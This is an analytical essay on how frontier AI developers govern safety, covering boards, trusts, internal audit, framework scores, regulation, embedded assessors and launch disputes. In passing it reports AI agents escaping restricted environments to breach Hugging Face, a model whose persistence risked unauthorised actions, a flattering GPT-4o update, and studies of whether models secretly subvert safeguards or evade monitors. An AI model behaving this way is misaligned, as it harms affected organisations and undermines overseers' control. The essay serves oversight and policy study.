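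A council that approves decisions has more formal power than the SAG, which makes recommendations. But a chief operating officer who helps run a council is an executive, so this looks more like executives deciding together than advisers challenging them. Google DeepMind also has no close counterpart to the SSC. The directors of its parent company, Alphabet, also oversee search, advertising and cloud computing, and they answer to ordinary shareholders.

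Anthropic's board is unusual because the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) holds a special class of shares that lets it elect and remove some of the directors. Under the terms Anthropic published in 2023, the number of directors the trust could elect was to grow with time and with the money the company raised, reaching a majority within four years. The trust appointed Jay Kreps, a software executive, in 2024 and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in 2025.

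Anthropic must also notify the trust before certain actions that could significantly alter the company. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. But a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic wanted a way to repair an experimental design, but shareholders would be most tempted to use this power during a bitter dispute with the trustees.

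The LTBT influences a launch mainly through the directors it has chosen, apart from its say over risk reports that rely on marginal risk. Replacing a director to stop a particular model would take too long. OpenAI's SSC is better placed to act on a single release, but the LTBT can better deal with a board that ignores safety year after year.

Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, joined the trust in January 2026. In August he left to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, reporting to its president, Daniela Amodei, and the four-person trust began to look for a successor, according to Business Standard. A trustee who might later want a job at the company has a reason to stay on good terms with its management, though nothing suggests that Cuéllar was lenient. A waiting period of a year or two between leaving the trust and joining the company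 would reduce the problem.

### What to tell a board, and when

Advising a board largely means deciding what directors see and when. Some of this reporting can be scheduled. Anthropic's first policy had the responsible scaling officer report to the board and the trust every quarter on how the company was carrying out the policy, including any failures. OpenAI promised its full board periodic safety briefings and its committee a briefing on the evaluations of each major model.

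Quarterly meetings suit slow subjects such as staffing, security projects and the models planned for the next year, but they are far too slow for a launch. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra only 27 days after its first public warning about the model. A committee that meets every 91 days has only about a 30% chance of meeting in a given 27-day period. Directors therefore need a notice when a model crosses a threshold, or when staff can no longer rule out that it has. OpenAI reached that point with Astra the night before it told the public, so a useful notice would have had to go out within hours.

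The safety lead also has to choose which papers go to the board. A board that gets only a slide presentation from the chief executive depends on the chief executive's summary of other people's summaries. Suppose a tester's doubt has to go from the test team to the report, then to the SAG, the leadership and finally the committee. If it has an 80% chance of being passed on at each of these four steps, it has about a 41% chance of reaching the directors, even if everyone is honest. Attaching the SAG's recommendation in its own words would remove one step, and attaching the outside testers' reports would bypass several.

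Few directors can check an evaluation, but they don't need to. They can ask what result would have led the staff to advise against the launch, and whether anyone wrote that down before the test. They can ask which reviewer is least comfortable with the plan, then talk to that person without the chief executive present. They can ask which approvals the company's rules require and look at the record of each one. Directors don't need to know computer science to notice when the company claims to have every approval but has no documents to show it.

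Directors can also ask how a new safeguard would have performed in the last incident. OpenAI answered this publicly in October 2026, after testing its improved monitoring system on a simulation of the July break-in at Hugging Face. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that an alert could have come about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, and more than 30 hours before they got into Hugging Face's systems. A director might then ask whether the engineers built the monitor with that attack in mind, because if they did, it may do worse against an attack they haven't seen.

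The illustration below shows the points that a one-page briefing should contain. The model, figures and dates are invented.

| Point | Specimen entry |
|---|---|
| Decision and deadline | The chief executive plans to approve the release of Model K on 9 May. Until then the committee can delay it without taking anything away from customers. |
| Thresholds | Model K has crossed our High threshold for cybersecurity. We cannot rule out that it has crossed the one for biology. |
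| Main evidence | It broke into 14 of 20 protected test systems. The previous model broke into 3. Our two biology tests disagree. |
| Weakest safeguard | Outside testers got past our filters in six hours. We have blocked their method but have not tested variations on it. |
| Remaining risk | We put the chance of serious misuse in the first six months at about 2%. It could be several times higher. |
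| Disagreement | Two of seven advisers would wait three weeks for another biology test. Their note is attached, unedited. |
| Approvals | Four of the five reviews our rules require are complete. A business partner began a trial in one country before the fifth. |
| Next report | 9 June, or within 24 hours of a serious incident. |

An executive who wants a quick launch would probably supply most of these entries willingly, but would be likely to leave out the disagreement and the missing approval. The safety lead should therefore write those two entries and send the page to the directors personally.

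### What OpenAI's directors heard in 2022 and 2023

OpenAI's board once had trouble getting this kind of information, according to people who served on it. Helen Toner, a director until November 2023, told The TED AI Show podcast in May 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's November 2022 launch from Twitter. She also accused Altman of giving the directors inaccurate information on several occasions about the company's few formal safety processes, leaving them unable to judge how well those processes worked.

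The ChatGPT complaint is fairly weak evidence of a safety failure, because OpenAI regarded the product as a modest research preview and developers could already use similar models. But it shows that when executives choose what to tell the board, they can leave out what becomes the company's most important product.

The disputes over GPT-4 bear more directly on the advisory view. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review their most capable models before release. According to Keach Hagey's March 2025 report in The Wall Street Journal, Altman told OpenAI's directors in late 2022 that the safety board had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4. Toner asked for the evidence and found that the safety board had approved only one.

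Around the same time, Microsoft tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 in its search engine, Bing, with users in India, without the joint board's approval. In Hagey's account, nobody told OpenAI's independent directors. One of them heard about the test from an employee in a corridor, on the way out of a six-hour board meeting. Hagey also writes that in 2023 Altman told Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, that the legal department had exempted GPT-4 Turbo, a later version, from joint review. When Murati checked, the company's top lawyer denied it.

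The India test had become public in June 2024, when the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo described it to The New York Times. Microsoft at first denied that the trial had used OpenAI's models, but later confirmed that a small test had included results from an early version of what became GPT-4. It also confirmed that the joint board had not reviewed the test beforehand but approved it later. Microsoft's account doesn't establish when Altman knew that the test had skipped the review, or whether he meant to keep this from the directors.

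OpenAI rejected the former directors' criticism. Bret Taylor, who chairs its board, said he was disappointed that Toner kept revisiting these issues. He pointed to a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which found that the old board dismissed Altman in November 2023 because of a breakdown in trust, not over product safety or the pace of development. Taylor and another director, Larry Summers, wrote in The Economist that they had found Altman forthcoming.

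That response answers a different question. A board that keeps getting unreliable answers about safety reviews can lose trust in a chief executive without concluding that a product is unsafe. OpenAI published only a short summary of the review, and the summary left out the India test. Taylor and Summers could describe how Altman treated the new board, but neither was a director in 2022.

The old board could dismiss the chief executive, which is the strongest power the advisory view can offer. It eventually dismissed Altman, but he was back within days. That power was no help with the India test, which had started before the directors knew about it. Toner's request for proof worked much better. It took no technical skill, and it exposed a false statement about a safety review before anyone had to rely on it. The SSC now has a recognised right to demand such records, and its chair can sit in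 on the company's board meetings. These are improvements, but the right to demand records is most useful when the committee already suspects that one is missing.

### The committee's part in the decisions of 2026

Very little public evidence shows how the SSC used its powers in 2026. Altman himself announced OpenAI's pause of some of its training in August. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026), he said the company had always promised to act if capabilities outpaced safety work. A second pause, in September, lasted 11 days. When OpenAI then held back GPT-6.1 Astra, Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" because it had become more persistent in finishing tasks and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns,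 as industry faces pressure* (2026) traced the delay to concerns that the company's researchers had raised.

In the GPT-6.1 decision, roles appear to have been divided as supporters of the advisory view hope. Executives acted on researchers' warnings, and the directors didn't need to overrule anyone. But the SSC may also have insisted on the delay in private, or learned of it only afterward. How much confidence the SSC deserves depends heavily on which of these happened, and that isn't clear from OpenAI's public statements.

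GPT-6 Astra's designation raised a harder question for the committee, because executives were in effect setting the standard that their own launch had to meet. Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a model at the Critical threshold for cybersecurity until it has specified what safeguards and security would be good enough at that level. OpenAI described the safeguards it required for Astra in the same post that announced the designation, and released the model two days later. Changes to the Preparedness Framework go through the SAG to the leadership for a decision, but the Frontier Governance Framework requires OpenAI to present any material update to the SSC.

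The SAG may not see every decision in the stage reviews, since OpenAI promised only that its conclusions "may be reviewed" with the group. In October, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed addressed an open letter to the SSC, so some safety researchers evidently expect it to matter (Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*).

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano, the SSC's newest member, put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three. He didn't think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level, and he wanted outsiders to judge developers by behaviour and results they could verify. The SSC could help outsiders judge its own work by publishing each year how many major models it reviewed before release and how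 often it asked for a delay. Confidentiality, which Kolter cites, is a fair reason to withhold the details of an unreleased model, but these yearly counts would reveal very little.

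## The view that safety leads need independent checks inside and outside the company

OpenAI's former directors learned about the India test by chance, in a corridor. People who want independent checks think arrangements built around a single safety lead have the same weakness, a lack of independent information. A research lead designs both the training and the tests of whether it worked. Anthropic's responsible scaling officer approves a report by the company's own specialists, and OpenAI's board committee gets its information from the leadership it oversees. If the original evidence is wrong, everyone who relies on it will probably make the same mistake.

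Supporters of this view want companies to employ safety leads, but they also want people with a different boss and different evidence to check for safety problems. They want the company to stay safe even if the lead misses something, resigns or gives in to the chief executive. A safety lead often owns shares in the company and works to the same launch date as everyone else, which makes a second opinion more valuable.

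One objection to independent checks is that they spread responsibility too thinly. Three reviewers can each assume that another has read the appendix. Other industries have had this problem for decades, and many companies deal with it by giving each group of reviewers a different task.

### The three lines model

In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) recommends that AI developers adopt the three lines model, which most listed companies use and is especially popular in finance. The first line makes the product and has ultimate responsibility for managing its risks. The second line provides the first line with expert help, but also monitors and challenges it. The third line is internal audit, a department that reports to the board and takes no part in the company's main business, though it is less independent than outside auditors and regulators.

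For example, the first line might build a filter against biological misuse and the second might test it. Internal audit would then check who chose the test, whether the filter could have failed it, and whether anyone acted on the result.

Heads of safety systems, alignment research and safeguards belong in the first line because they build the AI model or its protections. Some of them might dislike that description, since they may see themselves as the company's main check on danger. The second line includes a head of preparedness who assesses risks and challenges launch plans, a responsible-AI executive who sets standards for other people's products, and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. When OpenAI divided its preparedness work among research leaders in 2026, it moved that work closer to the first line. A head of policy who deals with governments is mostly outside the three-lines model, and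 the board and its committees sit above all three lines.

Anthropic's responsible scaling officer is harder to assign to one line, because the officer approves deployments, which is a first-line task, but also monitors compliance and handles complaints, which are second-line tasks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, also couldn't tell which line the post was in. The overlap matters because an officer who has approved a launch is badly placed to challenge it later.

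That leaves the third line. When Schuett wrote, none of the frontier developers seemed to have an internal audit function.

### What internal auditors would add

Schuett mainly argues that directors depend on executives, who may tell them what they want to hear. In a company with all three lines, a chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, and a chief audit executive tells it how far to trust that assessment. If a head of preparedness reports that a model is below the biology threshold, the audit executive might add that the testers had only two days with the model, or that the people who trained it also chose the tests.

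Schuett gives four reasons why a developer's tests might mislead. The company may never have tested for a particular ability. Laboratory results may not carry over to ordinary use. The people who test a model during training are often its builders, who want to release it. And most tests record only what a model does, so a model could pass by deceiving its testers. Auditors could sit in on discussions of worrying results and examine how staff choose their tests. Those with enough technical skill could also test for deception themselves.

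They could also check whether the company follows its own safety framework. Schuett expects staff to face pressure to comply only superficially when full compliance would mean an expensive pause. Much of this checking takes patience more than knowledge of AI. If one in five of a company's many product changes went ahead without a required approval, an auditor who asked for the paperwork on ten random changes would have an 89% chance of finding at least one unapproved change (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Helen Toner found a false claim about approvals at OpenAI by asking for the evidence, and an audit department would do that routinely.

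Schuett suggests that employees could also take concerns to the auditors, which would supplement any protection they have under whistleblower law. Auditors are independent of management but inside the company, so an employee could show them confidential material. He concedes that this is not a typical job for auditors.

Schuett also admits that internal audit slows things down. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4, and he thinks auditors would probably have found flaws in its methods, which might have delayed the launch by further weeks or months. He considers such a delay good for society, and possibly for the company. A more serious problem is that senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors who are officially independent. Few people know both auditing and frontier AI, and an auditor who can't follow the technical argument will be easy to put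 off with weak answers.

The evidence that internal audit works comes from other industries, where researchers have associated it with stronger controls and better fraud prevention, but well-run companies may be more likely to have good auditors in the first place. Fraud also tends to leave financial records, whereas a model's hidden ability may leave no trace until somebody finds the right test. Schuett doesn't claim that auditors would have prevented OpenAI's boardroom crisis of November 2023. Auditors would have had a fair chance of noticing the missing approval for the India test, though perhaps only after the test had begun.

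More checking isn't always better. A board that receives separate reports from auditors, testers and compliance staff can end up with what Schuett calls "assurance fatigue" and still miss a risk that none of them covered. He wants these groups to use the same terms and thresholds and, where appropriate, to submit joint reports. That would save directors time, but a joint report could hide a disagreement they need to hear about.

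### How a developer could set up internal audit

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) covers the practical choices, starting with what to audit. Auditors can examine the model, the systems around it, or how the company makes decisions.

Auditing decisions is cheapest, and its findings stay valid longest because committees and reporting lines change slowly. But it can miss technical failures. The credit agency Equifax had risk registers and written procedures for handling incidents in 2017, yet it left known software flaws unpatched and attackers exploited them. Auditing the model gives the most direct evidence of danger, but it costs the most and needs scarce specialists, and its findings go out of date quickly as people find new jailbreaks. Auditing the surrounding systems, such as access controls and monitoring, falls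 in between. A developer that can afford it should do all three, since each covers weaknesses in the others.

The company must also choose who does the audits. Employees know the company and can see secret material without sending it elsewhere, but outsiders may doubt that they can judge their own employer impartially. Auditors who come from the safety teams may also need a waiting period before they audit controls they helped to design. An outside firm looks more independent, but it needs access to secrets and may hope to sell the company other services. Gomez and colleagues think a mixture is best, with a chief audit executive inside the company who sets the plan and brings in specialists for particular audits. They note that the British bank Monzo started with a fully outsourced audit function in 2018 and had brought most of it in-house by 2024.

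High-risk areas usually get an internal audit once a year, but Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so three might appear between audits. They suggest more frequent audits after serious incidents, automated checks of some systems, and rapid reviews that take six to eight weeks. Even a six-week review would have finished too late for the release of GPT-6 Astra. Internal audit is therefore a poor way to decide on a particular launch and is better suited to checking whether the process behind several launches works.

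The company has to decide what auditors may see. Organisation charts, policies and written procedures show what it intends to do and how, which lets auditors judge whether a control is well designed. To find out whether staff use the control, auditors also need interviews and incident records. To audit a model, they need test results, logs and sometimes the model itself. The company can reduce the risk of leaks by setting time limits, monitoring auditors' sessions or having them work in a secure room. If it still refuses access, Gomez and colleagues want the auditors to state how this limits their conclusions.

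They acknowledge that methods for auditing some AI controls, such as tests of model behaviour, still need work, and that it isn't clear how auditors should divide the job with outside evaluators and the company's own safety teams. Someone would also have to audit any automated audit tools. The proposals are based on professional standards and experience in other sectors, so adopting them would be something of an experiment for an AI developer.

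### Scores for twelve safety frameworks

Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria from an earlier proposal, which was based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs that process. Each of these four areas counts for a quarter of the total score. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention, 25% for covering it partially and 100% for covering it in an exemplary way. One researcher scored governance, another scored the other three areas, and two more checked the results.

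The table gives the total, the governance score and three of the governance criteria. The executive risk officer is a senior person dedicated to risk, and the risk committee is made up of managers, not directors.

| Company | Total | Governance | Executive risk officer | Management risk committee | Internal audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 75% | 0% | 25% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
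| G42 | 24% | 38% | 25% | 90% | 25% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 25% | 0% | 50% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 25% | 0% | 0% |

Anthropic got 75% for its responsible scaling officer. G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, did best on the risk committee, which brings together its top lawyer, its head of technology risk and two executives for responsible AI. OpenAI got nothing in these three columns but 90% each for its Safety Advisory Group and its board's Safety and Security Committee.

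Stelling and colleagues deliberately set an ambitious standard, so the low totals are less damning than they look. It is more useful to compare each company's framework with what other companies already promise. A framework that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54% overall and 75% on governance, while the median company scores 18% overall and 20% on governance. Governance has the largest gap of the four areas. Nobody yet knows how to measure some of the risks from AI, but companies can copy a risk committee or an audit department from a bank, so it is hard to excuse weak governance on the grounds that the technology is new.

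The scores cover only what companies have written in their frameworks. OpenAI scored zero for a risk officer, although it had employed heads of preparedness, who were senior staff in charge of risk, since 2023. Google DeepMind lost marks when the third version of its framework replaced the names of its safety councils with "appropriate governance function", though the councils may have carried on as before. A company can also promise more than it does. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI had promised to share evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card, which is similar to a system card.

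A high score doesn't show that a safeguard is effective, because the scores mostly reflect whether a company has promised to do something. The scorers also had to interpret vague wording, and a slightly different reading of a few passages could put OpenAI ahead of Anthropic. SaferAI acknowledges that it helped write G42's framework, which came third. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy, written before the company dropped its general commitment to pause.

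### What laws and the White House accord ask for

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on companies whose general-purpose models could cause large-scale harm. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026. A company can show that it complies by signing a voluntary code of practice, but the law requires it to meet the duties whether or not it signs.

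According to Gomez and colleagues, the code requires each company that signs to decide and record who will assess whether its processes for managing these risks are adequate. The results must go to the board or an equivalent body. This is close to the third line's job, but the company can give it to an audit department, an outside firm or some combination. Schuett had thought the code might require an internal audit function, and wanted regulation eventually because developers shouldn't "grade their own homework".

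California's SB-53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that also covers models they use internally. Stelling and colleagues report that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, which is less than two years of the base salary OpenAI advertised for its head of preparedness. It's also unclear what counts as a violation. Violations are harder to detect when a framework is vague, so the law could discourage the specific commitments that outsiders most need.

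The White House accord of 29 September 2026 goes further on paper. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, now called SpaceXAI, signed it. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. But it is voluntary, so a company that appointed a friendly auditor, or none, would mainly risk embarrassment.

Courts may be a more intrusive check. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", and blames a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. Whether or not the allegations hold up, a court can order a company to hand over records that it wouldn't show an auditor of its own choosing, though lawsuits usually come after something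 has gone wrong.

### Robinson's argument from nuclear plants and airports

David Robinson, OpenAI's former head of safety transparency, doubts that more rules will be enough. He led the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, and published his criticism in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026.

Robinson thinks that OpenAI reached its current position by releasing models and fixing problems as they appeared, which the company calls iterative deployment. In an NPR interview, which WBOI published as *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), he said that this approach "worked well when we were dealing with chatbots" but that AI agents need far more care. A chatbot's bad answer usually does limited damage before someone corrects it, while an agent that breaks into another company's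 systems may have done the damage before anyone notices.

Robinson's models for a better approach are nuclear power plants and busy airports. An aircraft mechanic who has slept badly may tick the wrong box, but other safeguards should stop that mistake from causing a crash. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* quotes him as writing that AI labs work with "far less redundancy and rigor than this", even though an irreversible loss of control would do more harm than a single meltdown. He wants the labs to learn from safety experts in those industries. He also thinks Silicon Valley needs more humility, which doesn't come easily to people who have succeeded through extreme confidence.

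He is open to regulation, and told NPR that government could make this kind of redundancy "an expectation". But he argues that staff who are rushing from one launch to the next can follow a new rule without becoming more careful. If so, a safety lead's formal powers matter less than whether colleagues report their mistakes and whether managers allow time to look into them.

The comparison with aviation and nuclear power has limits. Those industries learned much of what they know from accidents, but AI accidents may be too harmful to learn from in the same way. Unlike a tired mechanic, an AI system might also try to defeat the next safeguard. In the interview, Robinson asked what happens if an AI system is better at escaping from its container than people are at keeping it in. He answered that developers will have to rely on building a system that wants to do the right thing. For the most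 capable models, then, redundancy gives researchers more time to work on alignment but can't replace that work.

OpenAI responded that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. Robinson's account is one person's view, and he says that he should have stayed to fight for change but found it almost impossible because the company moved so fast. Still, as a senior employee who helped to apply OpenAI's framework, he saw something that Stelling and colleagues couldn't. Their study ranked the framework second out of twelve, while he found the company's safety culture broken, and both judgements could easily be right.

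### OpenAI's embedded assessors

Outsiders had tested OpenAI's models for years before the company invited any of them to work inside it. OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* reports that independent testing of early versions before release began with GPT-4. These tests reveal much more about the model itself than about how the company trained it, what its monitors missed or how staff behave under pressure.

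On 12 September 2026 Anthropic pledged to bring in embedded evaluators with employee-level access, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. The table, based on thezvi's account, shows what each will do first. A dash means the account gives no length.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Length | What it can publish |
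|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Four months | Two reports, after any redactions |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | – | Findings, after any redactions |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks | Findings, except on models used only internally |
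| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | – | Some findings, but the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo's agreement is the best documented. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that the team will see relevant code and data, results from training runs and some of the models' written reasoning, and can question unfinished models. This is far more access than outside testers normally get. Apollo will use it to assess four claims: that training didn't reward models for subverting safeguards, that models don't subvert them even under determined testing, that models haven't tried to during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal any attempt. If Apollo finds that any of these claims is false, OpenAI might change how it trains its next model.

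OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or practicality, and may remove confidential evidence from Apollo's reports. It has agreed not to do either merely because the information makes it look bad. If OpenAI removes evidence, Apollo can explain how the removal affects its conclusions.

The terms for conversations with staff are stricter. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. They can't publish what an employee tells them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose that it declined, but readers wouldn't know whether the missing information was trivial or alarming.

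OpenAI has legitimate reasons for some of these limits. An employee may be mistaken, and a careless report could help someone steal a model or get round a safeguard. But interviews are among the main ways to discover that staff don't follow a written procedure, as Gomez and colleagues argue. An employee who knows about a shortcut may not want to describe it if the company will hear about the conversation.

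thezvi welcomes the programme and thinks OpenAI picked credible partners, but he doesn't accept that it fulfils Altman's pledge. The engagements are short, the assessors can't read staff messages on Slack, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. Most importantly, none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. In the terms Gomez and colleagues use, the assessors will examine models and the systems around them, but not the company's decisions. An assessor could therefore find a new kind of misbehaviour in a training run and never learn that a required review hadn't taken place.

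Some details support his criticism. METR had proposed a broad survey of misalignment, and OpenAI acknowledges that the agreed scope is narrower. METR also wanted to analyse internal incidents. thezvi thinks Goodfire's assignment looks much like contract work, and he cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned the idea down, which is some evidence of its independence, but people will reasonably ask whether a possible takeover target can be a tough critic.

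The three dismissed safety researchers who had written to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee also believe the company is retreating from the pledge. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise", according to the NPR report carried by Boise State Public Radio. Another, Mikita Balesni, recalls outside assessors haggling with OpenAI over small improvements in access weeks after Altman made the promise. Their dismissals give them a reason to think badly of the company, but they knew how it dealt with outside assessors better than almost anyone else who has spoken publicly.

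OpenAI describes the programme as a first phase. It told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. OpenAI says the work supports its commitment, under the White House accord, to independent assessments of its safety controls. That may well be true, since the accord seems to require less than Altman promised.

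The access may grow. OpenAI and Transluce plan to run a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027. It would cover more models and also look at how test results affect release decisions, which is much closer to what an internal auditor would examine. METR may also test OpenAI's monitoring more broadly, if the two can agree on the scope.

Anthropic made its pledge first, so it should face the same questions. It already had some practice letting outsiders examine its claims. For a 2025 pilot report on whether its models might commit sabotage, Anthropic gave METR written answers and interviews, and METR assessed where the evidence was strong and where it was limited. In its review of the August 2026 risk report, METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about whether the company's models might have crossed a threshold. Both reviews are encouraging signs that Anthropic can tolerate published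 criticism. But METR was judging reports that Anthropic had written, and Anthropic has now promised to let assessors work inside the company with an employee's access. To keep that promise, it would have to let them read internal messages and speak to staff it hadn't chosen.

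## Who prevails when safety advice and a launch collide

Outsiders can't read a developer's internal messages, so they have to rely on resignations, leaks and company announcements to learn what safety staff advised before a launch and what executives did about it. These sources give a reasonable picture of six cases at OpenAI and Anthropic. Safety staff appear to have lost the first three, all at OpenAI between 2023 and 2025. Caution prevailed in the other three, all in 2026.

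### The computing power OpenAI promised

When OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023, it promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, for use over the next four years. The team needed it for experiments on large models, because a method that prevents dishonest answers in a small model may fail in a larger one.

The promise was vaguer than it sounded. If OpenAI had 100 units of computing capacity that July, 20 units would have been a fifth of the total, but less than 7% once the company had 300. If OpenAI meant a fixed total for the team to use up over four years, the team's share at any one time could have been smaller still.

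ChatGPT, then eight months old, ran on the same kind of chips as alignment experiments, so any chip used for an experiment was unavailable for serving customers or training the next product.

Fortune reported in May 2024 that OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips, and that the team never came close to getting 20%. Its sources were about half a dozen people who knew how the team worked. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned that month. He wrote that the team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes been "struggling for compute", and that he had disagreed with the leadership about priorities for quite some time.

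The evidence that the team was short of computing power is strong. Leike, who ran the team, complained under his own name, and Sam Altman replied publicly that Leike was right that the company had a lot more to do. The size of the shortfall is less certain, because reports of it come from unnamed people and OpenAI has not published figures.

This dispute wasn't about a particular launch, so a veto over releases would not have helped. A team that loses some of its chips to products every month may never have a single decision to appeal.

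### Nine days to test GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, in the week Leike resigned and the day before Google opened its annual developer conference. In September, The Wall Street Journal reported that executives had wanted to launch ahead of Google. The executives asked safety staff for more thorough testing than originally planned but gave them only nine days. Staff worked 20-hour days and had no time to double-check their results. The Washington Post had earlier reported that the tests took one week, and that OpenAI invited employees to a launch party before testing began.

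The safety staff needed more time, but OpenAI kept to the launch date its leaders had set. Neither newspaper reported a formal recommendation against the launch. A member of the preparedness team told the Post that the staff hadn't skimped on the tests but didn't want to repeat such an intense process. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful.

Accounts of the result differ. According to the Journal, an analysis after the launch found that GPT-4o exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion, the ability to change people's beliefs. The system card published in August put the model only just inside "medium" for persuasion, which OpenAI's rules then allowed for release. If the system card was right, the rushed tests led to an acceptable decision. But OpenAI could not have known that when it planned the party, and a test does little good if the company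 has already decided what to do afterward.

The two newspapers relied heavily on unnamed employees, but their accounts of the schedule broadly agree, and OpenAI's comments partly support them. The rush is therefore fairly well established, but the evidence for the claim about persuasion is weaker.

### The flattering update

OpenAI withdrew its April 2025 GPT-4o update because it flattered users. The company wrote that it had launched the update on the strength of good user trials despite its expert testers' unease, and that this was the wrong decision.

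The commercial pressure came from usage figures. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that people in the trials were more likely to return daily to the version OpenAI chose. The testers had only an impression to weigh against those figures. They do not seem to have demanded a delay, and OpenAI has not said who decided against them.

Afterwards, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including deception and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was a tester's judgement and the user trials looked good. This is a real concession to safety staff, because the people who first notice a new kind of fault rarely have a measurement of it.

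This case has the best evidence of the three, since OpenAI had little reason to invent a mistake of its own. It is also the mildest conflict, because nobody had warned of a catastrophe and OpenAI could reverse the decision within days. Withdrawing a model would not undo an attack it had already helped someone carry out.

### Mythos from February to June

In the first case where caution prevailed, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos from the public because the model could find and exploit software flaws. Dario Amodei defended the company's record on X in October 2026. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary from Tech Trenches, reports that he said Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

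If Amodei's estimate is right, that was a substantial commercial cost. A lead of a few months is worth most while rivals have nothing comparable to sell, and Anthropic gave only selected organisations access for about four months. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei claims that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission.

The public record doesn't show what the safety staff advised about Mythos, or whether the responsible scaling officer (RSO) and the chief executive ever disagreed. In the month the delay began, Anthropic was dropping the general commitment to pause that GovAI described, so that commitment is unlikely to have forced the delay. The executives may have decided on the delay themselves, or the safety staff may have persuaded them.

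The delay gave defenders time to find and repair weaknesses, but according to Tech Trenches, an unauthorised group got access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it. The delay is beyond dispute, because customers could see that they couldn't use the model. Its cost, however, is an estimate that Amodei gave while defending Anthropic against critics.

### GPT-6.1 Astra stays on the shelf

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, while it was preparing to go public. It halted the release on 28 September because of its researchers' concerns, according to a timeline in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

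Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, attributed the delay to the model's persistence and the risk of unauthorised behaviour. Persistence is largely what customers pay for in an agent, because one that gives up when a program returns an error is not much use. But an agent that never gives up may treat a security restriction as another error to get around, and a simple filter might not have separated the useful persistence from the dangerous kind.

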